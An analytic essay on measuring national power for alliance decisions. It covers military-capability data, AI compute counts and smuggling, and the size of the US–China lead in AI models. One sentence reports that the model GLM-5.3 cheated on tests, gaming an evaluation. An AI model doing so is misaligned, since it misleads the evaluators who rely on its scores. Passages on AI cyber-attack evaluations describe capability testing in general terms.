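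The CINC data lack military spending or personnel figures for one side or the other in 32 of the 79 wars that Lindley and Schildkraut examined. Testing CINC on those wars therefore partly tests the remaining indicators.

Barnum and colleagues address the gaps in military spending data by combining many sources in a statistical model that estimates missing values and gives each figure a margin of error. When they used the improved data to update an earlier study of what makes states spend more or less on arms, the estimated effect of a rise in GDP was five times larger than before, and the estimated effect of having a democratic ally, which lowers spending, was three times larger. If the margins of error for two rivals overlap, a government knows that it cannot tell from its data which of them spends more.

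GDP figures can also change suddenly. In 2014 Nigeria updated its GDP calculation, which had given too little weight to newer industries such as telecommunications, and the figure rose by 89%. Its measured net resources, which depend on the square of GDP, rose to about 3.6 times their earlier level, although its factories and army had not changed. Squaring enlarges smaller errors too, so overstating GDP by 10% overstates net resources by 21%.

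### Why some conflicts become wars

Even with perfect data, the wars in these tests would be an unrepresentative sample, because states consider the balance of power when deciding whether to fight. If both governments can see who would win, the weaker one has good reason to concede without fighting. The wars that do occur will then come disproportionately from cases in which the two sides disagreed about their chances, or in which something the measures omit mattered a lot. *War Is in the Error Term* concludes that researchers may learn to predict which states get into crises, but that among states already willing to fight, predicting which crises become wars will probably be little better than chance.

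Much the same argument applies to the outcomes of wars as to their outbreak. A weak state that attacks a strong one has usually spotted some advantage, such as surprise, terrain or an opponent busy elsewhere. The stronger side therefore loses more often than it would if wars broke out at random, which makes a measure of power look less accurate than it is.

Lopsided wars raise every measure's success rate but do little to show which measure is best, because almost any sensible measure would favour the same side in most of them. In 38 of the 79 wars in Lindley and Schildkraut's data, the initiator was at least three times as strong as its target. CINC was nearly useless among closer contests. Initiators that were stronger than their targets, but less than three times as strong, did slightly worse than initiators that were weaker.

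This means C cannot treat a success rate of 70% or 78% as the chance that its own forecast will be right. If A attacked, it would pick a moment when a factor the measures leave out favoured it. A defensive coalition should therefore want a larger margin than the historical averages suggest.

The measures leave out resolve, among other things. A state fighting for its survival will usually accept losses that a distant opponent will not. Governments also differ in what they want from a war. Lindley and Schildkraut mention the common view that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, attacked Israel in 1973 knowing he could not win militarily. He hoped the war would bring enough international pressure to recover territory lost in 1967. Egypt did get the Sinai back through the peace treaty of 1979, so a test that counts the war as an Egyptian defeat is correct about the fighting but does not account for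 Sadat's aim.

### What two-sided wars leave out

The 54 wars Beckley studied had one state on each side, so they exclude both world wars and every other war in which allies fought together. They can show whether A would probably beat B, but C needs to know whether B and C together would beat A.

Lindley and Schildkraut provide some direct evidence. When an initiator was at least three times as strong as its target, it won 72% of the wars that no other state joined later, but only 25% of the eight that others did join. Other states aided the defender in five of those eight, and the initiator won none of the five. This is encouraging for states that hope to balance against a strong attacker, but eight wars is a small sample, and other states joined the defender in only nine of all 79 wars.

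The helpers also may not have caused the defeats. Some states wait to see how a war is going and then join the likely winner, so a few of these attackers may have been losing already. The data also leave out alliances that were strong enough to deter an attack, because no war followed. This omission biases the results in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

A more basic limitation is that counting wins tests only whether a measure ranks two states correctly, not whether it gets the size of the gap between them right. Whether a coalition of weaker states can outmatch a stronger one depends on that size. Suppose three states score 3, 2 and 2. The two weaker states total 4 and outmatch the strongest. Squaring every score gives 9, 4 and 4. The ranking is the same, so both versions of the measure would have the same success rate in wars between two states, but the weaker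 pair now totals 8 and falls short of 9.

Net resources and GDP differ in exactly this way when states have equal populations. Two-sided wars, however many, could not show which measure is right about a coalition, even assuming that power can be added up at all. The replications do not settle the question either, since net resources beat GDP in fewer than half of them. C should therefore treat it as an open question whether an alliance with B is hopeless or has good odds.

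All of this evidence also comes from a time when industry, wealth and conventional arms were the main sources of strength. Mauro Gilli, another contributor to the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, broadly accepts Beckley's case but warns that a technological revolution could make current sources of wealth and power obsolete. Analysts can't test compute or model capability against past wars in the same way, so for now they have to use judgment in deciding how much weight to give these measures.

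## Counting computing power and finding who controls it

Nobody knows how much an advantage in compute is worth in a war, but analysts can estimate how much compute exists. A handful of companies design nearly all AI chips, most of them publish accounts, and large data centres are visible in satellite images. The resulting totals are good enough to rank the leading states. Deciding which state a chip should count towards is harder, because the chip, its owner and its users may all be in different countries.

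### From sales to H100-equivalents

The most complete public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. For its online database *AI Chip Owners*, the group uses company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports to estimate how many chips the main designers have sold. It then converts the chips to a common unit and estimates each owner's share from disclosures and reports of large purchases.

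The unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. The conversion compares the maximum number of 8-bit (low-precision) calculations each chip can do per second. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The sales figures overstate how much computing power is in use. Chip designers record a sale when they deliver the chips, often to a company that assembles servers, and months can pass before anyone switches them on. World compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's annual review, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, a three-month delay means that about a quarter of the chips sold are not yet running. The delay has little effect on a comparison between two states if it is equally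 long for both.

The conversion can distort such a comparison more, because it ignores a chip's memory and how fast the chip exchanges data with others. Epoch AI has built a newer index that includes both. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit calculations grew only 2.6-fold. Chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, may also do less in practice than their rated speed suggests.

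Dividing the chips among owners takes the most guesswork, and a significant minority end up under "other". Epoch AI runs simulations with a range of values for each uncertain input and reports the middle 90% of the results. It estimated that Google's own chips provided almost 4 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Two owners' ranges can overlap even when one clearly has more, because an error in the total number of Nvidia chips raises or lowers both estimates together. Such shared errors largely cancel out in the contest formula.

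### From power and satellite images

An analyst can also estimate how many chips a data centre holds from the power it draws. Epoch AI puts a site's total power draw at roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers and cooling need electricity too. A site that draws 100 megawatts therefore has about 50 megawatts of chips. At 700 watts each, that is about 71,000 H100s, half the 143,000 an analyst would get by ignoring the overhead.

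Getting the type of chip wrong can cause an equally large error. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate the power capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. The site has an estimated 170 megawatts for computing equipment but only 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each, three times the rated power of an H100. Server overhead explains part of the gap, and Huawei's less efficient chips probably explain much of the rest.

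Measuring compute in gigawatts overstates how much a state with inefficient chips has. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to put China's share of world compute at around 11% in gigawatts, but about half that in H100-equivalents.

Building and power permits can reveal a site's capacity before construction starts, but developers don't always build what they have permission for. Adding planned sites to existing ones can greatly inflate the total. TRG Datacenters' ranking *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* puts the United States at 39.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Stanford HAI's figure of 17.1 million for the whole world. This may be because the ranking draws on an Epoch AI dataset that includes planned clusters.

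Lists of sites are also incomplete. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's list of more than 60 large data centres, some still under construction, accounted for about 27% of the world's deployed compute in July 2026. Images and permits work well for checking a claim about one data centre but poorly for calculating national shares.

### National and company shares

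Epoch AI now relies on customs records to estimate national shares of AI compute. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, a late stage of manufacture, so trade data can trace where they go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported on 27 October 2026 that, by this method, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

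Press reports of an earlier Epoch AI estimate gave the United States about 75% and China about 10%. The newer American figure of 72% covers everything since 2022, so the drop from 75% does not mean that America's share is shrinking. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the American share as 78% for the first half of 2026 alone. It also gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. China's share of compute is lower because it depends more on weaker chips.

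Counting by owner gives a different result. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of world compute, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. Google owned around 25%. Epoch AI calculated from the same data that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

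Other published figures measure different things. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that the United States and China have 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI. Its source is a June 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, which estimated that about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large chip clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. The figure was more than a year old when CNAS last updated its index in August 2026. The underlying data covered only 10 to 20% of the world total, according to *Epoch AI*, a news brief from Tech Jacks Solutions.

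| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by destination, since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Compute by owner | end of 2025 | 71% (five companies only) | just over 5% |
| Large clusters by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |

Using the newer total of 82% instead of 90% nearly doubles the share left for everyone else, from 10% to 18%. That difference would matter to a middle power looking for partners other than the two leaders.

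Stanford HAI also reports that the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Most of these sites have little to do with frontier AI, and a small server hall counts the same as a campus with a million chips. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China.

### One stock of chips, four national totals

Suppose a firm from A owns a data centre in C and rents it to users in B. The data centre has 100,000 H100-equivalents, on chips designed by another firm in A. The example includes two other sites, but the three sites are not the states' total compute. The site in A has 300,000 H100-equivalents on chips designed in A, and A's firms own and use it. The site in B has 200,000, half on chips designed in B and half on chips designed in A, and B's firms own and use it.

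| H100-equivalents counted by | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 300,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Owner | 400,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| User | 300,000 | 300,000 | 0 |
| Supplier of the chips | 500,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

If A and C allied against B, the same set of chips would give them twice B's compute when counted by location, an equal amount when counted by user and five times as much when counted by supplier.

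Real data centres are often this mixed. CNAS lists a "sovereign" AI cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. It serves the emirate's government, but an American company, Oracle, provides the cloud service. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the government-backed infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. Within the United States, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of a large data centre, Colossus 1, and Anthropic as its user. A count by owner would credit Anthropic with almost no compute.

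Models that come from yet another country complicate the count further. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread, an effect that none of the four totals would show.

In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish where firms have their headquarters from where they operate, and warn that neither establishes government control. For an alliance decision, it helps to ask what each government could do in a crisis. If a firm based in country A runs a data centre in country C for users in country B, A's government could order the firm to cut off those users. C's government could cut the power or seize the building, though it might struggle to run the chips without the firm's help. B's government could do none of these things, but its users would keep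 any model they had already trained there and copied home. Location also determines who can attack a site, and Iran has already targeted data centres with drones.

*AI Sovereignty* mentions those attacks and proposes a measure that separates the compute a state can use from the compute it controls. The first is a total in zettaFLOPS, or thousands of billions of billions of calculations per second. At the H100's 8-bit speed, one zettaFLOPS is about half a million H100-equivalents. The second is the share of that total that comes from sovereign sources:

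AI sovereignty = sovereign zettaFLOPS / total zettaFLOPS

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a parallel ratio does the same for frontier models. In the example, B's users have 300,000 H100-equivalents, 200,000 of them in B's own data centre, so B's score is 0.67. If chips from A do not count as sovereign, the score falls to 0.33.

The paper calls its measure notional and allows both readings. It compares compute to air power, where a state that buys foreign aircraft still depends on its supplier, and one that borrows an aircraft carrier may lose access to it. If A cut B off, B would lose its rented chips that day, but the imported chips in its own building would keep working until they wore out or became obsolete. The looser definition is therefore better suited to a war that lasts months, and the stricter one to a rivalry that lasts years.

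A sovereignty score also depends on the opponent. In a dispute with a fourth state, B could probably keep using all 300,000. An analyst therefore needs to know how much compute B would have left if its likely enemies cut off everything they could, and no published table gives that figure.

### Smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese buyers have a reason to buy smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is roughly a third of China's total compute. At the top of the range, most of China's compute would be smuggled.

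The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with indictments and press investigations that describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents leaving legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively. This agreement is encouraging, although the same chips may appear in the evidence for both.

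The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI allows for a detection rate between 10% and 80%. If investigators had found 300,000 chips and that was 80% of the total, the total would be 375,000. If it was only 25%, the total would be 1.2 million, before deducting chips that never reached China.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, which is close to Epoch AI's count of 466,000. Both figures count chips, not H100 equivalents, and many of the smuggled chips are faster than an H100.

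Trade records give some independent support. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Statistics from two trading partners rarely match exactly, but routine errors are unlikely to explain a sixfold gap.

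Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate in December 2026 that Nvidia had complied with export controls, but acknowledged that he now believed computers with its chips were being smuggled. *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) reported his remarks. Nvidia has an interest in playing smuggling down, so the admission is good evidence that it happens, but not of its scale.

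*The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on the testimony, values the restricted chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At the prices in the two largest cases on Epoch AI's list, that would buy about 560,000 to 650,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to the median estimate. This only weakly supports the estimate, because both figures may be based on the same cases.

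Epoch AI's ownership figures imply a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but they leave out smuggled chips. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips to China's total raises its share from just over 5% to about 9%, with a range of roughly 7% to 14%. Even at 14%, China would be far behind the United States. The uncertainty would matter more in a contest between China and a coalition of middle powers.

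### Rented, domestic and undeclared compute

Chinese companies can rent foreign cloud capacity more easily than they can smuggle chips, because rented chips never have to cross the border. Neither Epoch AI's ownership figures for China nor its smuggling estimate includes this rented capacity. US rules generally permitted such rentals as of April 2026, but in November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses this compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. If the US government can't find out, a smaller government is unlikely to be able to either.

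Some of this compute would count as Chinese if Beijing approved its import. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) describes a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for shipment to the mainland in late 2026. Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so approval would add about as much compute as the median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

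Chinese-made chips are a smaller gap in the count for now. Epoch AI's sales data cover only the largest chip designers, so they miss Chinese makers other than Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Three times that output would still be under an eighth of Nvidia's. The main limit on Huawei's output is the supply of fast memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

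Undeclared data centres distort a list of sites more than a count of sales. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the figures for known Chinese clusters as lower bounds because China discloses little about them. But a secret site still needs chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones. If a government buys chips openly and installs them in a secret site, the sales count already includes them in the world total and probably in the right national total. A site that runs on smuggled or domestic chips can escape both counts, and without agreed inspections outsiders may never find it.

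### Compute as a national statistic

One proposal is to treat a country's compute as a national statistic, a "gross domestic intelligence" reported alongside GDP. This would fill a gap, since CINC has no indicator for compute. Some governments already treat compute this way. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) notes that China aimed for 300 exaFLOPS of national computing capacity in 2025, and *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports a much larger goal for the end of the decade.

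An exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second, but chips do fewer per second when the numbers are more precise. The 2030 target equals about 5 million H100-equivalents if it refers to 8-bit calculations and about 10 million if it refers to 16-bit ones. The 2025 target was for 32-bit calculations, so comparing the two directly could be badly misleading. A target also rewards officials for installing chips, whether or not anybody uses them.

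A "domestic" measure would also ignore who owns and uses the computing power. GDP counts what a country produces within its borders, whoever owns the factory, while gross national income counts what its residents earn. Gross domestic intelligence would credit C with the whole data centre on its territory, even though A's firm owns it and B's users rent it. Governments would need at least three versions of the measure, one each for location, owner and user.

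Some AI compute also does not provide the kind of intelligence that matters for power. Google and Meta use much of it to choose advertisements and recommend content, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the top AI laboratories were not using much of the world's supply. A state could in principle redirect this capacity in an emergency, as car factories once switched to making tanks, but nobody knows how quickly.

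The use of steel in CINC is a useful precedent for counting computing power. In the early twentieth century steel production was a good indicator of a state's strength because guns, ships and railways needed steel and few countries could make it in quantity. Later steel became cheap and widely available, and advanced weapons came to depend more on electronics, so even accurate tonnage figures were no longer a good indicator. By 1980 the Soviet Union made over 40% more steel than the United States but was falling behind in computing.

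Compute today resembles steel when steel was a good indicator of power. It is scarce, a few countries have most of it, and more of it still produces better AI. It could lose its value as an indicator if states learned to do as much with far less compute. There are some signs of this. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). But a state with more compute can use the same efficiency gains, so they do not remove its lead. Efficiency matters most for tasks where a fixed level of AI is good enough, because extra chips add little beyond that level.

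Compute could become a misleading measure of power much faster than steel did, which took decades. World compute has been more than tripling each year, so a year-old figure is less than a third of the current total. Composite AI indices, which combine compute with measures such as talent, can go out of date in the same way. A government that uses compute in an alliance decision should note the date and unit of every figure and check regularly whether the states with the most chips still have the best models.

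## Estimating model capability and the size of a lead

An analyst needs a measure of model capability to check whether the states with the most chips also have the best models. Evaluators give models sets of test tasks, called benchmarks, and combine the results into an index. They can then express the gap between two models as a capability lead, which is how long the follower takes to reach a level of capability after the leader has reached it. Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between two and eight months behind the best public American ones. The range is wide mostly because the estimates use different tests, models and dates.

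### From test results to an index

One benchmark covers a narrow range of skills, and developers do not all report the same ones. An index gets round this by estimating how hard each task is and how capable each model is at the same time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, borrows a method that psychologists developed for exams. CAISI (2026) explains it in an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The chance that a model solves a task is

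p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. A program finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. Because it estimates difficulty too, a model that solves half of a hard benchmark scores higher than one that solves half of an easy one.

CAISI scales its scores so that a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

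Epoch AI has a similar index, built with a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Its scale is arbitrary. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, notes that Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. A model 8 points below that is 5% behind. If Epoch AI had given the two reference models 30 and 50 points instead, the same model would be 11% behind.

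Percentage gaps on such an index therefore mean very little. An analyst can't add up the scores of a coalition's members, or use scores as S and T in the contest formula, which depends on their ratio. The state-run China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the US-China gap had fallen to around 3%, the lowest on record. Without knowing what a score of zero stands for, a reader can't tell whether 3% is small or large. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), combining many benchmarks lets the index cover more, but its units then don't correspond to anything outside the tests.

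An index also needs weights, as CINC does. CAISI gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A government that mainly fears attacks on its power grid should look at the cybersecurity score separately.

### From points to months

An analyst can convert a lead from points into months by looking up when the leader first reached the follower's score. Suppose the leader released models that scored 100 on 1 January 2025, 106 on 1 July, 112 on 1 October and 120 on 1 January 2026. The follower released models that scored 100 on 1 July 2025 and 112 on 1 January 2026.

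| Date | Leader's best | Follower's best | Gap in points | When the leader reached the follower's score | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | 106 | 100 | 6 | 1 January 2025 | 6 |
| 1 January 2026 | 120 | 112 | 8 | 1 October 2025 | 3 |

The gap grew in points but halved in months, because the leader had sped up. The leader gained one point a month in the first half of 2025 and nearly three a month at the end of the year. The gap in months is roughly the gap in points divided by the leader's monthly gain, so a shorter lead in months does not always mean that the follower is catching up in capability. If the leader slowed down, the gap could shrink in points and grow in months.

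In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were about 7 points and three months behind the best models overall. By May 2026, its estimate had risen to 8 points and four months behind closed models, which developers keep on their own servers.

The length of a lead also depends on the day it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lead had grown to 93 days because no other open-weight model had beaten Kimi's score. If a follower launches a model two months behind the leader and needs six months to release its next one, it will be eight months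 behind just before that release.

The lag at launch is better for comparing how fast two laboratories work, but a government that has to decide today will find the running figure more useful. The launch date is also debatable, because Willison (2026) noted at the time, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that Moonshot had offered the model through its own online service since 23 October. Counted from that date, the lag at launch was only 52 days.

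### Estimates from 2026

The gap looks wider in cybersecurity than in general ability, which Raschka's figures cover. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model in this field, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Two governments have published tests of Chinese models. In May 2026, CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and, in cybersecurity, to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on short tasks,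 but only to the older Opus 4.5 on simulated attacks against whole networks. UK AISI had estimated a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

| Source | Model | What the tests cover | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days (64 at launch) |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
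| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |

These figures do not show a steady trend, since each row has a different model or set of tests. The agreement between CAISI and UK AISI on GLM-5.2 is the most reassuring result, because their separate cybersecurity tests matched it to the same American model.

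The gap between open-weight and closed models can differ from the gap between countries. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December by Raschka's count, so the United States was about three months behind China in open-weight models while leading overall. The open-closed gap can be used to estimate how far China is behind only as long as China's best models are open-weight. If Moonshot kept its next model closed, the open-closed gap could widen while the gap between the two countries narrowed.

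The open-closed gap is more useful for judging states that have no leading laboratory. Any government with enough chips can download and run Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a state like C need never be much further behind the frontier than the best open-weight model is. It would still depend on developers elsewhere to release newer models.

### Errors in the scores

A test is saturated when the best models all score close to 100%, so the scores no longer show which model is better. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of mathematics problems and Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger Anthropic model, scored 99.5%. The set has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points. On PortBench, where models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. An index made up mostly of old tests would hide that difference.

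Saturation can also make a long lag look like a tie. SemiAnalysis, a research company, compares each generation of models on the benchmarks of its time. GPT-4o scored 95.5 on the set used for its generation, and China's DeepSeek V3, which came out seven months later, scored 94.1.

Public tests have another weakness, because developers may train on the published questions or similar ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put open-weight models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI found the same pattern with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, and by 34 points on PortBench, a test CAISI keeps private. DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied a lag of about two months instead of eight.

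CAISI also has a stake in the result. It belongs to NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department, and the Commerce Secretary responded to its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek by announcing that "American AI dominates". But CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek reported results on tests it had picked itself. The eight-month figure is therefore more credible than the two-month one, though other private tests might give a different number.

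The test setup can affect a score as much as the model does. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. Astra therefore leads or trails Fable depending on which of Astra's scores an analyst uses. The standard setup is fairer for ranking models, but an adapted one is closer to what a determined military could get out of a model it already has.

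Smaller choices in test setup also affect scores. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai on its mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. UK AISI did not tune its setup for open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Tests can also overestimate ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which some right answers did not reflect real ability.

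All these comparisons miss models that laboratories have not released. Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If both sides wait three months between finishing a model and releasing it, the public lead matches the real one, but if the leader waits four months and the follower one, a public lead of three months means a real lead of six. Leaders that hold models back for safety reasons will look weaker than they are, and governments may have other motives for hiding what they have.

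Some models are available only to approved users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields must apply to use Mythos. A test of Fable's ability to attack networks would mostly measure its safeguards.

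CAISI's July results suggest how much restricted models can affect the size of a lead. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, the best public American model scored 41%, and Mythos Preview, then restricted, scored 57%. Including Mythos Preview widens the American lead from 20 points to 36. CAISI had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have achieved even the 41%. An ally of the United States should count Mythos Preview's score only if it expects to get and keep access to the model.

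### Learning from the leader's outputs

A follower can narrow the gap by distillation, in which its developers send a stronger model many questions and train their own model to give similar answers. This lets them avoid much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes distillation as a way for China to offset its limited access to chips.

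On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. They have a point, since the practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

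The more important disagreement is about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. This is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, but it doesn't show how capable Chinese models would be without distillation. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) agreed with the official, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

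If the official is right, Chinese models should fall further behind when American companies block suspicious accounts or keep their best models private. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap may grow to as much as nine months. But Chinese laboratories face export controls as well as a crackdown on distillation, so a wider gap would not show which was responsible.

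A distilled model gives the follower power of its own, at least for a while. Like the imported chips in B's data centre, it keeps working after the leader cuts off access, so the source of its skills makes no difference in a short war. The source could matter a great deal over a long rivalry, because a follower that relies on distillation has to wait for each new model from the leader and would struggle to overtake the leader. C could therefore count a distilled model in full when judging B's strength today, but should forecast B's progress from what B's laboratories have achieved without help, although nobody has published a good estimate of that.

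Distilled models may also be weaker than their scores suggest, if they do best on the kinds of question their developers thought to ask. This could explain the larger gaps on private tests, but training on published questions could also explain them.

### What a lead could be worth

In some contests only rank matters. Suppose two states are looking for the same flaw in a piece of software, and whoever finds it first can exploit it or repair it. If the better model always finds it first, a lead of two weeks gives the same advantage as a lead of a year. In the contest formula, this means a very high m. C would then need to know only who is ahead, but the estimates for the top American models are too close for C to tell even this with confidence.

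A small difference in reliability between two models matters more when a task has many steps. UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with one try at each, would complete the whole attack in 72% of attempts. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete it in 38%.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, reached step 17 of the same attack on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. But Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. If that rate held, 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts can therefore make up for a weaker model, especially if the model is cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that a run on this network cost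 $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6. The simulation did not include defenders, who might notice the failed attempts on a real target.

For other purposes, a model is either capable enough or it isn't. In an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call Claude Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

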